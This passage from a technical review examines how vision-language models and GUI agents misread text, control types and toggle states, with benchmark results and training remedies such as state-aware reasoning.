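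Sun and colleagues then trained Qwen3-VL-8B on solutions it had written to typed questions, paired with images of those questions, and its accuracy on the images rose to 92.7%. This remedy probably wouldn't stop valid-word errors, because copying a label doesn't involve working through a solution. A wrong answer to a question about text in a screenshot also doesn't prove that the model misread the text. Across the models and tasks in the study, transcription error rates predicted accuracy poorly, with a correlation of only 0.16.

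### Lost detail, word pieces and clean training text

Lost image detail could also explain errors that produce valid words, since a model that can't make out the letters has to guess. Liang, Ying and colleagues tested this in *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (2026) with DeepSeek-OCR, which compresses a page into relatively few visual tokens. They compared ordinary text with made-up words of random letters at three levels of compression.

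| DeepSeek-OCR setting | Precision on ordinary text (%) | Precision on random letters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny (fewest visual tokens) | 88.0 | 19.8 |
| Small | 95.2 | 42.1 |
| Base (most visual tokens) | 97.9 | 61.7 |

Moving from the tiny to the base setting added 10 points on ordinary text but 42 on random letters. With ordinary text, the model uses its knowledge of language to fill in much of what compression loses, so it can score well even when it sees the letters poorly. PaddleOCR-v5, a conventional OCR system, read the random letters in the original images with 89.5% precision, so they were legible before compression.

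Perhaps few of these failures replace the text with a real word. DeepSeek-OCR, for example, read "EYuoV" as "E'vuol", which isn't a word either. Liang and colleagues found clearer cases of real-word substitution when they replaced words in a sentence with absurd ones. The model read "Squeaker" as "Square" and "rebound" as "rebroadcast".

Lost detail and the language prior can contribute to the same error. In the "Paynt" example, blur reduces the image's odds from 100:1 to 4:1. But lost detail can't explain why models misread some SceneFaith words until the surroundings were made grey, since the words themselves hadn't changed. It may explain more of the remaining errors in some models than in others. Cropping to the word reduced Qwen's rewriting rate from 24.3% to 7.6% but didn't improve Claude's. The crop also changed the framing, so clearer detail may not account for all of Qwen's improvement.

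Another possible cause is that models write in tokens. A common word such as "Paint" may be a single token, while "Paynt" may need two or three. Liang and colleagues remark that models seem to force random letters into familiar tokens, but they didn't test this. Tokens can't be the whole explanation, because a model needs the same tokens to write a misspelling whether or not its surroundings are grey. The effect of tokens is also hard to separate from that of the prior, because DistilGPT2 scores a string token by token, so a misspelling that splits into many tokens will usually get a low score.

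Training on clean text probably helps cause the preference for real words, rather than being a separate reason for misreadings. If nearly every training image shows correctly spelled words, that preference will rarely cause mistakes during training. Training on misspelled text should then reduce misreadings, but the size of the effect is uncertain. In *When Semantics Mislead Vision*, training on about 10,000 edited images raised two models' TextHalu-Bench scores by only 1.0 and 0.8 points.

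Cheng and colleagues got a much larger gain by training on 600 images, half of them blurred. Qwen3-VL-4B's exact-match score on clear text rose from 66.1% to 83.4%, and further training that rewarded correct or nearly correct spelling added less than a percentage point. They describe this as a pilot and call for tests on independent data. A model trained mostly on misspellings might begin to misspell ordinary words, so a fair test would include both misspelled and correctly spelled words.

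### Cut-off and unreadable text

The prior may also have let Ferret-UI read the cut-off label that Apple's OCR software got wrong. If the edge of the screen hides part of a letter, the image may barely favour one reading over another, and the model can then choose the right one based on which word is more likely. This is a single example, and Apple's developers didn't test whether the prior was responsible.

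The same guessing is risky for usernames and reference numbers, where the missing characters could be almost anything. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing?*, trained a model to leave unreadable characters blank. Their benchmark, KIE-HVQA, has 400 test questions about identity cards, receipts and similar documents with some of the text blurred or covered. Models must copy every character a person could still recognise, even if it is damaged, and replace each unreadable one with a space. If the "e" in "Beautiful" is partly covered and the "t" and "i" are hidden, the model should keep the "e" and leave spaces for the other two letters.

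He and colleagues first trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL on worked examples of reasoning about damaged text. They then used reinforcement learning, rewarding answers for matching the clear characters, the damaged characters and the final text. The model's average score was 52.2 after the first stage and 58.1 after the second, compared with 30.2 for GPT-4o. Its score on damaged characters was 61.3 with all the rewards, but 44.2 when only the clear characters were rewarded. Its results on ordinary text-reading tasks barely changed.

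Some of the lead over GPT-4o probably comes from learning the benchmark's unusual answer format rather than from better restraint, since GPT-4o scored only 22.8 even on the clear characters. It is also uncertain how much the training improved the original Qwen model, because the paper lists identical scores for the smallest and largest Qwen models in every category, which looks like a copying mistake.

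Newer models still tend to supply a real word when the text is hard to read. With moderately blurred text in SceneFaith, GPT-5.5 gave the conventional spelling 40.2% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 22.7%. The instructions didn't give the models the option of leaving a gap, and Cheng and colleagues hadn't fully checked that the blurred words were still readable. Training a model to leave gaps might reduce these guesses, but it wouldn't necessarily help with a clearly printed misspelling such as "Paynt".

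## Mistaking one kind of control for another

An element's type is the kind of control or content it is, such as a button, tab, switch, text field or picture. On the Flite screen, "Go Premium" is a button. Its appearance is a beach photo with a star and two words, its function is presumably to open a page that sells a subscription, and its state is enabled. These properties can vary separately. If the designer replaced the photo with a plain blue background, "Go Premium" would still be a button. "Save" is also still a button when it is greyed out.

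A control's type can be harder to see than its colour or wording because type describes how the control behaves when someone uses it. A screenshot contains only clues to that behaviour, such as a border, an underline or a position at the bottom of the screen.

### Three errors in Ferret-UI

When Ferret-UI had to name the type of element in a given box, it sometimes mistook a large button for a picture. The button contained a picture, an icon and some text, such as "Go Premium". The Ferret-UI paper reports that the model tends to name whichever part takes up the most space. The model recognised one part but failed to group the parts into a single control. A large picture is already easy to see, and the paper doesn't credit the enlarged sub-images with any improvement on this error.

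The question may also be ambiguous. Suppose the premium button is 700 pixels wide and 300 high, and the photo fills all but the bottom 50 pixels. The photo's box then covers 83% of the button's box, so a question about one looks much like a question about the other.

Some older systems handled grouping as a separate step. The one described in *Screen Parsing* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) detected individual elements, predicted how they were nested, and then classified the groups. The paper points out that a flat list of elements can't represent these relationships. Ferret-UI has to predict both the grouping and the type in a single answer.

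In another case, a button lay over a row of tabs and Ferret-UI called it a tab. It made the same mistake with icons in that position. The model seems to have relied too much on the button's neighbours. Such context is often useful, since a short word in a row at the bottom of a screen is usually a tab. The Ferret-UI paper links this error to the one with the picture button, because in both cases the model misjudged how elements relate. It doesn't report that sub-images helped with this error either.

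Sub-images did help with small icons surrounded by text. The basic version often classified these icons as text, and in the published example only the version with sub-images gave the right type. Lost detail is therefore a plausible cause, but the basic version may also have classified the surrounding text instead of the icon, which would make this error similar to nearby-text substitution.

### When two labels can both be right

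For *MUIAnno*, Parvez, Mufti and colleagues (2026) had six people with design experience label 1,000 iPhone screens using 36 element types. The definitions of these types are sensible, but some ordinary elements fit more than one type.

| Element | Types it could fit | What a tap does |
|---|---|---|
| A hotel card that opens the hotel's page | Card, button | Opens a page |
| A text link with a coloured background and rounded corners | Clickable text, button | Opens a page |
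| A three-dot icon that opens a menu | Icon, button, dropdown menu | Opens a list |

A model that calls the hotel card a button may have understood everything an agent needs to know. A useful test is whether the two labels lead to different expectations about what the element does. "Card" and "button" lead to the same expectation if the model knows that the card is clickable, whereas "picture" usually suggests something different from "button" because most pictures do nothing when tapped.

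The number of control types in a labelling scheme also affects the error count. Gurbuz, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Moving Beyond Sparse Grounding with Complete Screen Parsing Supervision*, use 55 types for web pages and list other datasets with as few as one. If a scheme counted tabs as buttons, Ferret-UI's confusion between them would not count as an error.

Even expert annotators need clear rules. In *MUIAnno*, about 14% of the initial annotations needed correction, though this includes misplaced boxes and missed elements as well as wrong types. Under its guidelines, annotators label an icon inside a button separately from the button, so the premium button and the star inside it would each get a label.

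Ferret-UI's labels came from a detector and rules for grouping its output, so some of the model's "wrong" types may only be mismatches with that software's output. On one screen advertising AirPods Pro, the detector treated the text, the image and the "Buy" button as a single element, which no single type clearly fits. But calling a small icon "text" would be wrong under almost any labeling scheme. The picture button is between these two cases, because its correct type depends on whether the box refers to the whole control or its largest part.

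### Predicting whether an element can be tapped

Li and Li define tappability prediction as predicting whether a person would perceive an element as tappable. The model answers yes or no and doesn't have to name the element's type. Their Spotlight model had an F1 score of 88.4%, compared with 78.4% for the basic Ferret-UI, 72.9% for the version with sub-images and 47.6% for GPT-4V. Adding Ferret-UI's elementary tasks to its training, including the one on naming types, made no significant difference.

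Keen You and colleagues suspected that noisy labels caused Ferret-UI's lower score. They labelled 30 test examples themselves but couldn't settle five of them without using the app. Their answers agreed with GPT-4V's 76% of the time but with the dataset's labels only 8%. These percentages match 19 and 2 of the 25 clear examples.

Random noise is unlikely to explain such low agreement, because meaningless labels should still have matched many of the researchers' answers by chance, and these were nearly always the opposite. The researchers may have chosen examples whose labels looked wrong, or someone may have swapped yes and no. A swap would be an easy mistake. *MP-GUI* (2025), for example, which also uses a dataset called Taperception, tells its model to output 0 for clickable elements and 1 for others. Swapped labels could also help explain GPT-4V's low score, since Ferret-UI had been trained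 on them and GPT-4V hadn't.

Bad labels alone wouldn't explain why Spotlight did better, because its training and test labels came from the same source. It may have learned the dataset's quirks more thoroughly. The small sample shows that the scores don't reliably measure what people would tap, but it doesn't show that Ferret-UI was the better model.

### Element types on web pages

*WebUIBench* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested 29 models on screenshots from 719 websites. In one task, element classification, models identify which HTML tags appear on the page. HTML tags are the names that web code gives to elements, and the task covers only "input", "button" and "img". In another task, models answer questions about visual attributes, including text and background colours and whether corners are rounded.

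| Model | Element classification (%) | Visual attributes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3 | 79.8 |
| NVLM-D, 72 billion parameters | 81.5 | 63.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.9 | 80.7 |
| Qwen2-VL, 7 billion parameters | 78.3 | 67.3 |
| Qwen2-VL, 72 billion parameters | 71.1 | 78.9 |
| InternVL2.5, 26 billion parameters | 65.9 | 67.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 63.9 | 70.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 42.4 | 70.8 |
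| InternVL2.5, 78 billion parameters | 41.6 | 73.8 |

The element task is multiple choice with four options, so guessing would score about 25%. None of its questions is about the type of a particular element, so a model can answer correctly after recognising one obvious button, even if it would mistake every other button on the page for a picture.

The correct answers also come from code that the model isn't given. A link can look exactly like a button without having a button tag, while the "input" tag covers text fields, checkboxes and some buttons. A model could identify a control correctly from its appearance and still be marked wrong. This may contribute to the odd results, such as the 78-billion-parameter InternVL2.5 scoring well below the 26-billion-parameter version.

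The attribute scores measure how well a model identifies a control's appearance, not its type. GPT-4o mini scored much higher on attributes than on tags, which is consistent with that difference. However, colour questions give partial credit for a similar colour, so the two columns aren't directly comparable. Most of these models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better on both tasks.

### Finding groups of controls

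The UI-Vision benchmark, which supplied some of the click tests described earlier, also has a grouping task. Nayak, Jian and colleagues (2025) asked models to draw a box around a group of five to ten related elements, such as "Formatting Tools", in desktop software. A language model formed the groups from boxes drawn by people, and human reviewers checked the resulting 311 questions.

Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest average IoU, at 30.8%. GPT-4o scored 20.0%, and SeeClick, a model trained to operate interfaces, scored only 5.1%. Gemini's precision was 67.8% and its recall 36.9%. If these describe area, as they usually do for boxes, about two thirds of the area it predicted was inside the right region, but its predictions covered little more than a third of that region. This resembles Ferret-UI naming part of a button instead of the whole. Nayak and colleagues also found that some commercial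 models drew boxes larger than necessary. When open models were uncertain, they tended to choose a small element whose label shared a word with the question.

The task doesn't directly test the picture-button error, because a toolbar is a group of separate controls. A model could fail to outline the toolbar and still recognise every button in it.

In *AutoGUI-v2* (2026), GPT-5 scored 31.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 77.6% at locating functional regions, both behind the leading open models. But GPT-5 was among the best at multiple-choice questions about what a region does, so its difficulty may have been in giving the region's location, not in recognising its purpose. All the models did worse when the instruction gave a region's function instead of describing the region.

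### Type recognition in newer models

Parvez and colleagues also tested newer models on their 1,000 labelled iPhone screens. Each model had to list every element with its type and a box around it. GPT-5.4 had an F1 score of 70%, Claude Opus 4.6 67% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 55%. The open models Llama 4 Scout and Gemma 4 31B scored 44.5% and 41.6%. An answer counted only if the type was right and the box had an IoU of at least 0.5, so the scores don't separate wrong types from missed elements and loose boxes.

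The same researchers published results for each type of element in *Context-Aware Workflow Decomposition for Automated Mobile UI Annotation* (Parvez, Mufti and colleagues, 2026). They asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to find one type at a time. Precision is the share of its answers that were right, and recall is the share of the labelled elements it found.

| Type requested | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
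| Plain text | 54.5 | 31.8 |
| Label | 51.6 | 40.3 |
| Button | 42.3 | 46.2 |
| Image | 36.1 | 76.7 |
| Icon | 19.7 | 30.1 |
| Card | 17.5 | 69.8 |
| Tab | 15.7 | 86.1 |
| Clickable text | 12.2 | 74.6 |

Gemini found most of the tabs but gave about five wrong answers for every correct one. Asking only for tabs probably led it to include anything that resembled one. When the prompt also asked for related types, precision for clickable text rose from 12.2% to 24.3%. That was the best result from many combinations of types, so some of the gain may be luck. But comparing the alternatives could plausibly help, because the same short word can be a tab in a navigation bar, a link in a paragraph or a label beside a switch.

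These results depend heavily on the test's design. Gemini's F1 score was 35% with all eight types in one prompt, compared with 55% in the earlier test with 36 types. When the researchers split the eight types between two prompts, GPT-5.4 reached 74%. In that comparison, the published precision, recall and F1 scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemma 4 31B are identical, which may be a copying error.

Gurbuz and colleagues come closer to measuring separately how well a model locates elements and how well it recognizes their types. One of their scores compares the total area of a model's boxes with the area of the labelled elements. A stricter version also requires the types to match. Qwen3-VL-2B scored 22.8% on the first and 5.1% on the second. After training on the researchers' web pages, it scored 58.5% and 16.6%. The trained model covered the right parts of the page much better, but the types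 it assigned still often differed from the labels.

This gap is measured by area, so one large container can outweigh dozens of icons, and the gap doesn't show what share of elements got the wrong type. The labels are also imperfect. Web code was too inconsistent to supply reliable types, so the researchers had Qwen3-VL-8B assign them. As with Ferret-UI, the scores partly measure agreement with another model.

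### When the type changes the action

On a phone, a single tap operates most controls. If an agent mistakes the "Go Premium" control for a picture but taps it anyway because the words match the instruction, the error makes no difference. It matters if the agent decides that a picture can't be tapped and looks for another way to subscribe.

Other elements need a different action. *GUI Knowledge Bench* (2025) gives the example of clicking a switch to toggle it but double-clicking a file to open it. *GhostUI* (2026) tests hidden interactions on phones, where models must find the right element and choose among nine gestures, including a long press and a swipe. An element's type alone may not be enough to determine the gesture, since identical-looking list items can respond to different gestures in different apps.

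In one of its published answers, Ferret-UI described "Repeat, Never" on a calendar screen as a text field. In the iPhone's calendar, that row opens a list of choices, so an agent that tried to type a new value would fail. The model also gave the "All-day" switch a label that included the date and the words "Starts" and "Ends", apparently joining text from separate rows.

Misclassifying a control can also make the right gesture risky. Tapping a tab usually just changes the view, while tapping a button might buy or delete something. If a "Book now" button lay over Flite's row of tabs, an agent might mistake it for another tab and tap it to see what was there.

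## Misreading whether a control is on or off

A control's state is its current condition, such as on, off, selected, expanded or disabled. Unlike its type, its state can change with every click. State matters most for toggles, such as switches and checkboxes, which a click flips between two states. On the Flite screen, price alerts are on and trip alerts are off. If the user says "Turn on trip alerts", the agent should click the trip alerts switch. But if the user says "Turn on price alerts", the agent should do nothing, because a click would turn them off.

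To set a switch correctly, an agent has to see its current state, work out which state the user wants, and decide whether to click. It might read a grey switch as on, misunderstand "Stop telling me about prices", or click a switch even though it knows the switch is already on and the user wants it on. If a click is needed, the agent also has to hit the switch, which is a grounding problem.

### Pairs of opposite instructions

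Ferret-UI's scores don't distinguish on from off. Wu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *See, Think, Act*, built a test for toggles. They took phone screenshots from six public datasets, keeping those whose instructions contained phrases such as "turn on" or "disable". Software marked the clickable elements. Two vision-language models, Qwen-2-VL-72B and GLM-4V, then labeled each element, shown in a red box, with whether it was a toggle, what it controlled and whether it was on. The researchers kept the 40,918 toggles on which both models agreed.

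Each toggle produced two samples with opposite instructions. If Wi-Fi is off, "turn on Wi-Fi" requires a click, while "turn off Wi-Fi" requires the agent to report that the task is complete. This gave 81,836 samples, 73,652 for training and 8,184 for testing. Exactly half the samples in each set require a click. The researchers removed the red boxes before testing, so agents had to find the toggle themselves. Because the instructions name the desired state, the test provides little evidence of how well agents infer it from vaguer requests.

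A click earned full credit if it landed inside the toggle's box or no more than 4% of the screen away from the labelled point. This limit is stricter than the 14% common in such tests, but on the Flite screen 4% is about 72 pixels vertically, so a click on the next switch in a tightly packed list could still earn full credit.

### What an agent that always clicks would score

Half the samples in this balanced test need a click. An agent that always clicks, regardless of the screen's state, chooses the right type of action on those samples, and with perfect aim it earns full credit on all of them, for a score of 50%. An agent that never clicks and always reports that the task is complete also scores 50%, without having to locate any toggles.

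The first two rows below show these imaginary agents. The others show what Wu and colleagues measured.

| Agent | Clicks when a change is needed (%) | Clicks when no change is needed (%) | Right type of action (%) | Needed clicks made and on target (%) | Full credit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always clicks, perfect aim | 100 | 100 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Never clicks | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| GPT-5 | 91.9 | 36.1 | 75.4 | 15.3 | 37.1 |
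| GPT-4o | 97.0 | 48.8 | 72.4 | 6.6 | 27.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.9 | 60.1 | 68.7 | 21.9 | 30.3 |
| Qwen-2-VL-72B | 96.2 | 20.7 | 87.6 | 53.9 | 66.4 |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 95.4 | 30.7 | 81.7 | 60.0 | 64.1 |
| GUI-R1-7B | 97.6 | 40.4 | 78.3 | 49.3 | 54.1 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 95.0 | 39.2 | 76.6 | 49.0 | 53.6 |
| UI-TARS-7B | 94.3 | 48.3 | 67.1 | 54.9 | 47.5 |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 98.5 | 64.1 | 67.2 | 52.1 | 44.0 |

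Every model clicked at least 90% of the time when the toggle needed changing, but an agent that always clicked, whatever the toggle's state, would too. The second column, which covers toggles that were already correct, is more informative. GPT-5 still clicked 36% of the time and OS-Atlas 64%. For every model, the opposite mistake, reporting the task complete when a click was needed, occurred in less than 4% of cases.

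So the models have a strong bias towards clicking, but the control's state still affects what each of them does. The first two columns would be equal for an agent that ignored the state, but the gap between them ranges from 34 points for OS-Atlas to 76 for Qwen-2-VL-72B.

Wu and colleagues attribute the bias to poor reasoning. Training data probably contributes too. People rarely ask an assistant to turn on something that is already on, so in most recorded examples of "turn on Wi-Fi", the right action is a click.

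### Missing the switch

GPT-5 chose the right type of action 75% of the time, but its full-credit rate was 38 points lower, below that of an agent that never clicks. The gap comes from clicks that were needed but missed the toggle. These misses make up 61% of GPT-5's failures, 62% of GPT-4o's and 55% of Gemini's. When GPT-5 correctly chose to click, it hit the toggle only 17% of the time, while every open model hit it at least half the time.

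Some of these misses may come from the test's setup. The researchers gave the commercial models the prompt written for UI-TARS, which asks for coordinates without specifying a scale. If a model answered in pixels instead of using the expected 0 to 1,000 scale, a correct click would count as a miss.

A second study also suggests that some commercial models have trouble clicking switches accurately. *FineState-Bench* (Ji, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could click the part of a control that changes its state. The standard prompt states both the current and the desired state, so the model doesn't have to recognize the state or decide whether to act. GPT-4o hit the active part of a switch 10% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 54%, and UGround-7B, an open model trained to locate elements, 72%. The percentages are consistent with a sample of only 39 switches, so chance could move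 them by 10 to 15 points, but chance can't explain the gap between GPT-4o and UGround.

Inaccurate clicking can also hide a model's bad decisions. In the toggle study, GPT-5 clicked in 36% of the cases where no change was needed but hit the toggle in only 3%. OS-Atlas, which clicks more accurately, hit it in 29%. If GPT-5 clicked more accurately but made the same decisions, it would change more settings by mistake.

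However, some of these unneeded clicks may have been aimed at a different setting or a back button rather than the toggle. For every model, a smaller share of clicks landed on the toggle when no change was needed than when one was (31% versus 56% for Qwen-2-VL-72B).

### Seeing the state and acting on it

An agent may click a switch unnecessarily because it misread the switch's state, or because it read the state correctly but didn't use it. To test which, Wu and colleagues gave six open models the labelled state in the prompt.

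| Clicks when no change is needed (%) | Ordinary prompt | Prompt gives the current state |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2-VL-72B | 20.7 | 7.7 |
| GUI-R1-7B | 40.4 | 26.8 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 39.2 | 28.2 |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 30.7 | 30.0 |
| UI-TARS-7B | 48.3 | 42.7 |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 64.1 | 61.7 |

Qwen-2-VL-72B's unneeded clicks fell by almost two thirds, so many of them probably came from misreading the control's state or not checking it. Those of OS-Atlas and AgentCPM barely changed. Reading the state more accurately wouldn't have helped these two models much, because they kept clicking even when the prompt told them whether the control was on or off. They may have learned to treat "turn on" as an instruction to click, or to ignore additions to their usual prompt.

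The researchers didn't run this test on the commercial models, but they did try prompting those models to pay attention to the toggle's state. Unneeded clicks fell from 36% to 15% for GPT-5, from 49% to 26% for GPT-4o and from 60% to 33% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The prompt contained no new information about the screen, so the models could apparently detect the state in many of the cases they had got wrong. A general reluctance to click doesn't fully explain the improvement, since GPT-5's clicks fell by 21 points when no change was needed but by only 5 when one was.

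Prompting greatly improved the models' decisions about whether to click. Full-credit scores, which depend heavily on how accurately a model aims its click, stayed below 50% for all three commercial models. Wu and colleagues conclude that prompting brings no fundamental improvement, which is a fair description of the full-credit scores but not of the decisions about whether to click.

*GUI Knowledge Bench* comes closer to testing perception alone. It marks the relevant part of the screen and asks a multiple-choice or yes-or-no question about its state, so the model doesn't have to click anything. OpenAI's o3 answered 83.0% correctly, Gemini 2.5 Pro 81.2%, GPT-5-Chat 78.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 74.8%. Two smaller models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and UI-TARS-1.5-7B, scored 53.2% and 49.5%. The percentages are consistent with a set of 218 questions, which is small enough that the order of the top three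 could be due to chance.

These questions test more than whether a control is on or off. In one, a "What's New" panel covers part of a Safari window, and the model must judge whether the panel blocks the icons behind it. GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro said it did, but the labelled answer is that it didn't. Three models scored much higher on a set of interface questions when they were given answer options (79% to 85%) than when they had to answer in their own words (47% to 57%).

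The researchers also turned 39 of the benchmark's questions into tasks. For example, one question asked whether search results were restricted to Japan, and the matching task was to turn that restriction on with a single click. Even when they had answered a question correctly, five commercial models completed the matching task at most 20% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro never did. The researchers attribute this to poor aim, which fits the toggle results.

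### Labels that came from other models

Two models produced the toggle study's reference answers, so Wu and colleagues checked 200 of the answers by hand. In that sample, 91% of the states and 92.5% of the descriptions of what the toggle controlled were right. Given the sample size, the true figure for states could plausibly be from about 87% to 95%.

A wrong state label makes the expected action wrong for both samples in a pair. If Wi-Fi is on but labeled off, the expected action is a click for "turn on Wi-Fi" and no click for "turn off Wi-Fi". At a label error rate of 9%, an agent that read every toggle perfectly and always decided correctly would match the expected type of action only 91% of the time. An error rate of 9% can't account for unneeded click rates of 36% to 64%, so it doesn't undermine the main finding, but it matters more when comparing agents that score close to the top.

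Keeping only the labels on which both models agreed should have removed many mistakes. Each model was right about 80% of the time in a sample of 100, so if their mistakes were independent, about 94% of the labels they agreed on would be right. The percentage in the manual check was lower, perhaps by chance, or perhaps because the two models tend to misread the same toggles.

Qwen-2-VL-72B came first among the nine models, but it had also helped label the test, which gave it two advantages. The test left out toggles on which it disagreed with GLM-4V, the other labeller, and many of these were probably hard to read. Where both labellers had made the same mistake, Qwen could also get credit for repeating it. Its lead over AgentCPM, a much smaller model, was only 2.3 points of full credit, so the order of the two is uncertain.

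Qwen labelled every toggle correctly when a red box marked it, but when it had to carry out an instruction without the box, it clicked unnecessarily about one time in five. A model that can read a marked switch evidently won't always find the same switch and check it before acting.

### Training an agent to check first

Wu and colleagues propose a training method called State-aware Reasoning (StaR). Before acting, the agent writes down the toggle's current state, the state the user wants, and then whether they differ. It clicks only if the two states differ. For "Turn on price alerts" on the Flite screen, it would write that the switch is on and that the user wants it on, and then report that the task is complete.

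The researchers rewrote the 73,652 toggle samples to include this reasoning, then trained four small models on them. They mixed in recordings of ordinary phone tasks so that the models wouldn't lose their other skills. In recordings that involved a toggle, they added the reasoning only at the step where the toggle appeared. At earlier steps, they included a note that the toggle wasn't on the screen yet.

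| Before → after StaR training | Full credit (%) | Clicks when no change is needed (%) | Needed clicks made and on target (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Atlas-7B | 44.0 → 79.7 | 64.1 → 3.5 | 52.1 → 63.0 |
| UI-TARS-7B | 47.5 → 77.9 | 48.3 → 3.5 | 54.9 → 59.2 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 53.6 → 77.6 | 39.2 → 3.7 | 49.0 → 58.9 |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 64.1 → 79.0 | 30.7 → 2.5 | 60.0 → 60.5 |

The full-credit rate rose by 35.8 points for OS-Atlas, 30.4 for UI-TARS, and 24.0 and 14.9 for the other two models. Between 79% and 98% of each gain came from samples where the right action was to do nothing. The models' aim improved much less, and after training they still failed on about two in five samples that needed a click.

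All four trained models chose the expected type of action about 96% of the time, while a perfect reader would score 91% if the manual check reflects the whole test. Either the labels are more accurate than the check suggests, or the trained models learned some of the labelling mistakes, since the same two models labelled both the training and test data. The training and test screens also came from the same datasets, with 92% of the test samples from one of them, Android in the Wild, so the gains may be smaller on unfamiliar apps.

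To test how much of the improvement comes from writing out the reasoning, the researchers retrained OS-Atlas with either the current state or the wanted state left out. Full credit reached 73.4% without the current state and 73.9% without the wanted state, compared with 79.7% for the complete version and 44.0% before training. Each reduced version therefore kept over four fifths of the gain. Much of that remaining gain probably comes from thousands of training examples in which the right response to "turn on" is to leave the switch alone. The complete reasoning still clearly reduced unneeded clicks, to 3.5%, compared with 16.0% without the current state and 14.4% without the wanted state.

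Prompting the models to use the same reasoning, without training them, worked less well. It raised full credit by 15.4 points for UI-TARS, 7.4 for GUI-Owl, 6.1 for OS-Atlas and 0.4 for AgentCPM.

### Results on a live phone

In a screenshot test, the agent gets one attempt and isn't shown the result. The researchers therefore also ran three of the models on an Android emulator, a program that simulates a phone, where clicks change the settings. The 20 tasks included turning Bluetooth on or off, switching off an alarm and turning on YouTube captions. In four tasks, Wi-Fi or Bluetooth was already in the requested state.

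| Tasks completed out of 20 | Before StaR | After StaR |
|---|---|---|
| OS-Atlas-7B | 2 | 11 |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 4 | 8.5 |
| UI-TARS-7B | 7 | 8 |

(A half point means the agent completed one part of a two-part task.) OS-Atlas's improvement is probably too large to be luck. UI-TARS completed only one more task, which could easily be luck, although its screenshot score had risen by 30 points. The agents also had to find the right settings page, and training them to check a switch doesn't help if they never reach that page. Wu and colleagues don't give separate results for the four tasks that required no change, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from fewer unneeded clicks.

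In one published case, the untrained OS-Atlas received the instruction "turn wifi on" when Wi-Fi was already on. It misread the switch as off and clicked it, which disconnected the phone. It then kept switching Wi-Fi on and off without finishing. After training, it recognised that Wi-Fi was on and stopped.

### Expanded, selected and disabled elements

Other states have received less attention than on and off. *CAP* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eight browser agents on 198 long tasks, most of which involve several real websites. The agents averaged 9.2% at recognising whether a collapsible panel is expanded, one of the lowest scores for any visual skill in the test. Across all visual skills, the agents scored between 23% and 58%.

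An automated judge scores the agent's final answer and the web pages it cites, not its clicks. An agent can lose the point by never reaching the page, failing to open the panel, or leaving a detail out of its answer, so agents didn't necessarily misread 91% of panels. Graduate students with an hour per task scored only 34% on visual skills overall, mostly because they overlooked a requirement somewhere in a long task.

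Models can have difficulty opening a panel even when the prompt gives its state. In tests of this by Ji and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash located the right panel 52% of the time but hit the part that opens it only 4% of the time. UGround located the right panel 96% of the time but had the same 4% rate for hitting the part that opens it.

Xu and colleagues also define skills for recognising disabled or selected calendar dates, disabled table cells, and selected or disabled items in a folder tree. They don't discuss how agents scored on these skills, and their list of 56 visual skills doesn't include reading a switch or checkbox.

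A selected category is easy to mistake for an expanded one, because a single click may highlight a category without opening it. *ComputerSD* (2026) trains agents using feedback on each action. In one example, an agent looking for a setting in the LibreOffice office suite gets feedback not to assume that a category in the options menu is open, because it is "only selected, not expanded".

An agent that recognises that a button is disabled still has to work out what would enable it. Designers often add a short explanation for human users, such as "Enter a date to save". *Affora* (2026), a study of interface design for agents, found that explaining why a control was disabled did not consistently help agents.

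There is little evidence on how well the newest models read any of these states. The most recent commercial model in the toggle study is GPT-5, and Xu and colleagues ran their commercial browser agents in late 2025. *EvoGUI* (2026) tests newer models, such as versions of GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, on 3,000 questions about how screens change from one step to the next. But it groups the questions by features such as the type of action, not by whether a control is on or off. No published test appears to measure how often today's strongest models click a switch that is already in the right position.

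## What these errors do to an agent's actions

Suppose Flite also sells business travel, and a small firm asks an agent to pay Flite's invoice 1047 and make sure payment alerts are on. The firm's accounting site lists invoice 1047 for $480. The row below it lists another supplier's invoice for $840.

If the agent reads the amount from the wrong row, it gets $840. This does no harm if the site fills in the payment automatically when the agent opens invoice 1047. But if the agent has to type the amount into a bank form, the firm overpays by $360.

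If the agent reads "Flite" as "Flight", it searches for the wrong payee. When the search finds nothing, the agent wastes a few steps. But if the firm also has a supplier called Flight Supplies, the agent may pay the wrong company.

Suppose a switch for payment alerts is already on. If an agent misreads it as off and clicks it to turn the alerts on, the alerts stop. A user can turn them back on later, but nobody gets an alert about an $840 payment made in the meantime.

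The same misreading can be harmless, reversible or permanent, depending on what the software does next. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) had people score the side effects of 440 successful agent runs on a similar scale. A run got full marks if the agent changed nothing beyond the task, half marks if the extra effect was negligible or the agent undid it, and zero if the effect lasted, such as deleting an email the agent was only supposed to read. Fifty-nine runs got half marks. One got zero, and the researchers removed its score as a safety concern. About one successful run in seven included something the user hadn't asked for. The scores don't show how many of these actions began with a misreading, and they leave out failed runs, where lasting damage may be more common.

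### Why a wrong reading can pass unnoticed

A click on blank space usually leaves the screen unchanged, so the agent can see from the next screenshot that the click failed. Typing the wrong amount, $840, into the bank form leads to an ordinary confirmation page. The agent has also recorded $840 in its notes, which therefore match the page, so it has to go back to the invoice to find the mistake.

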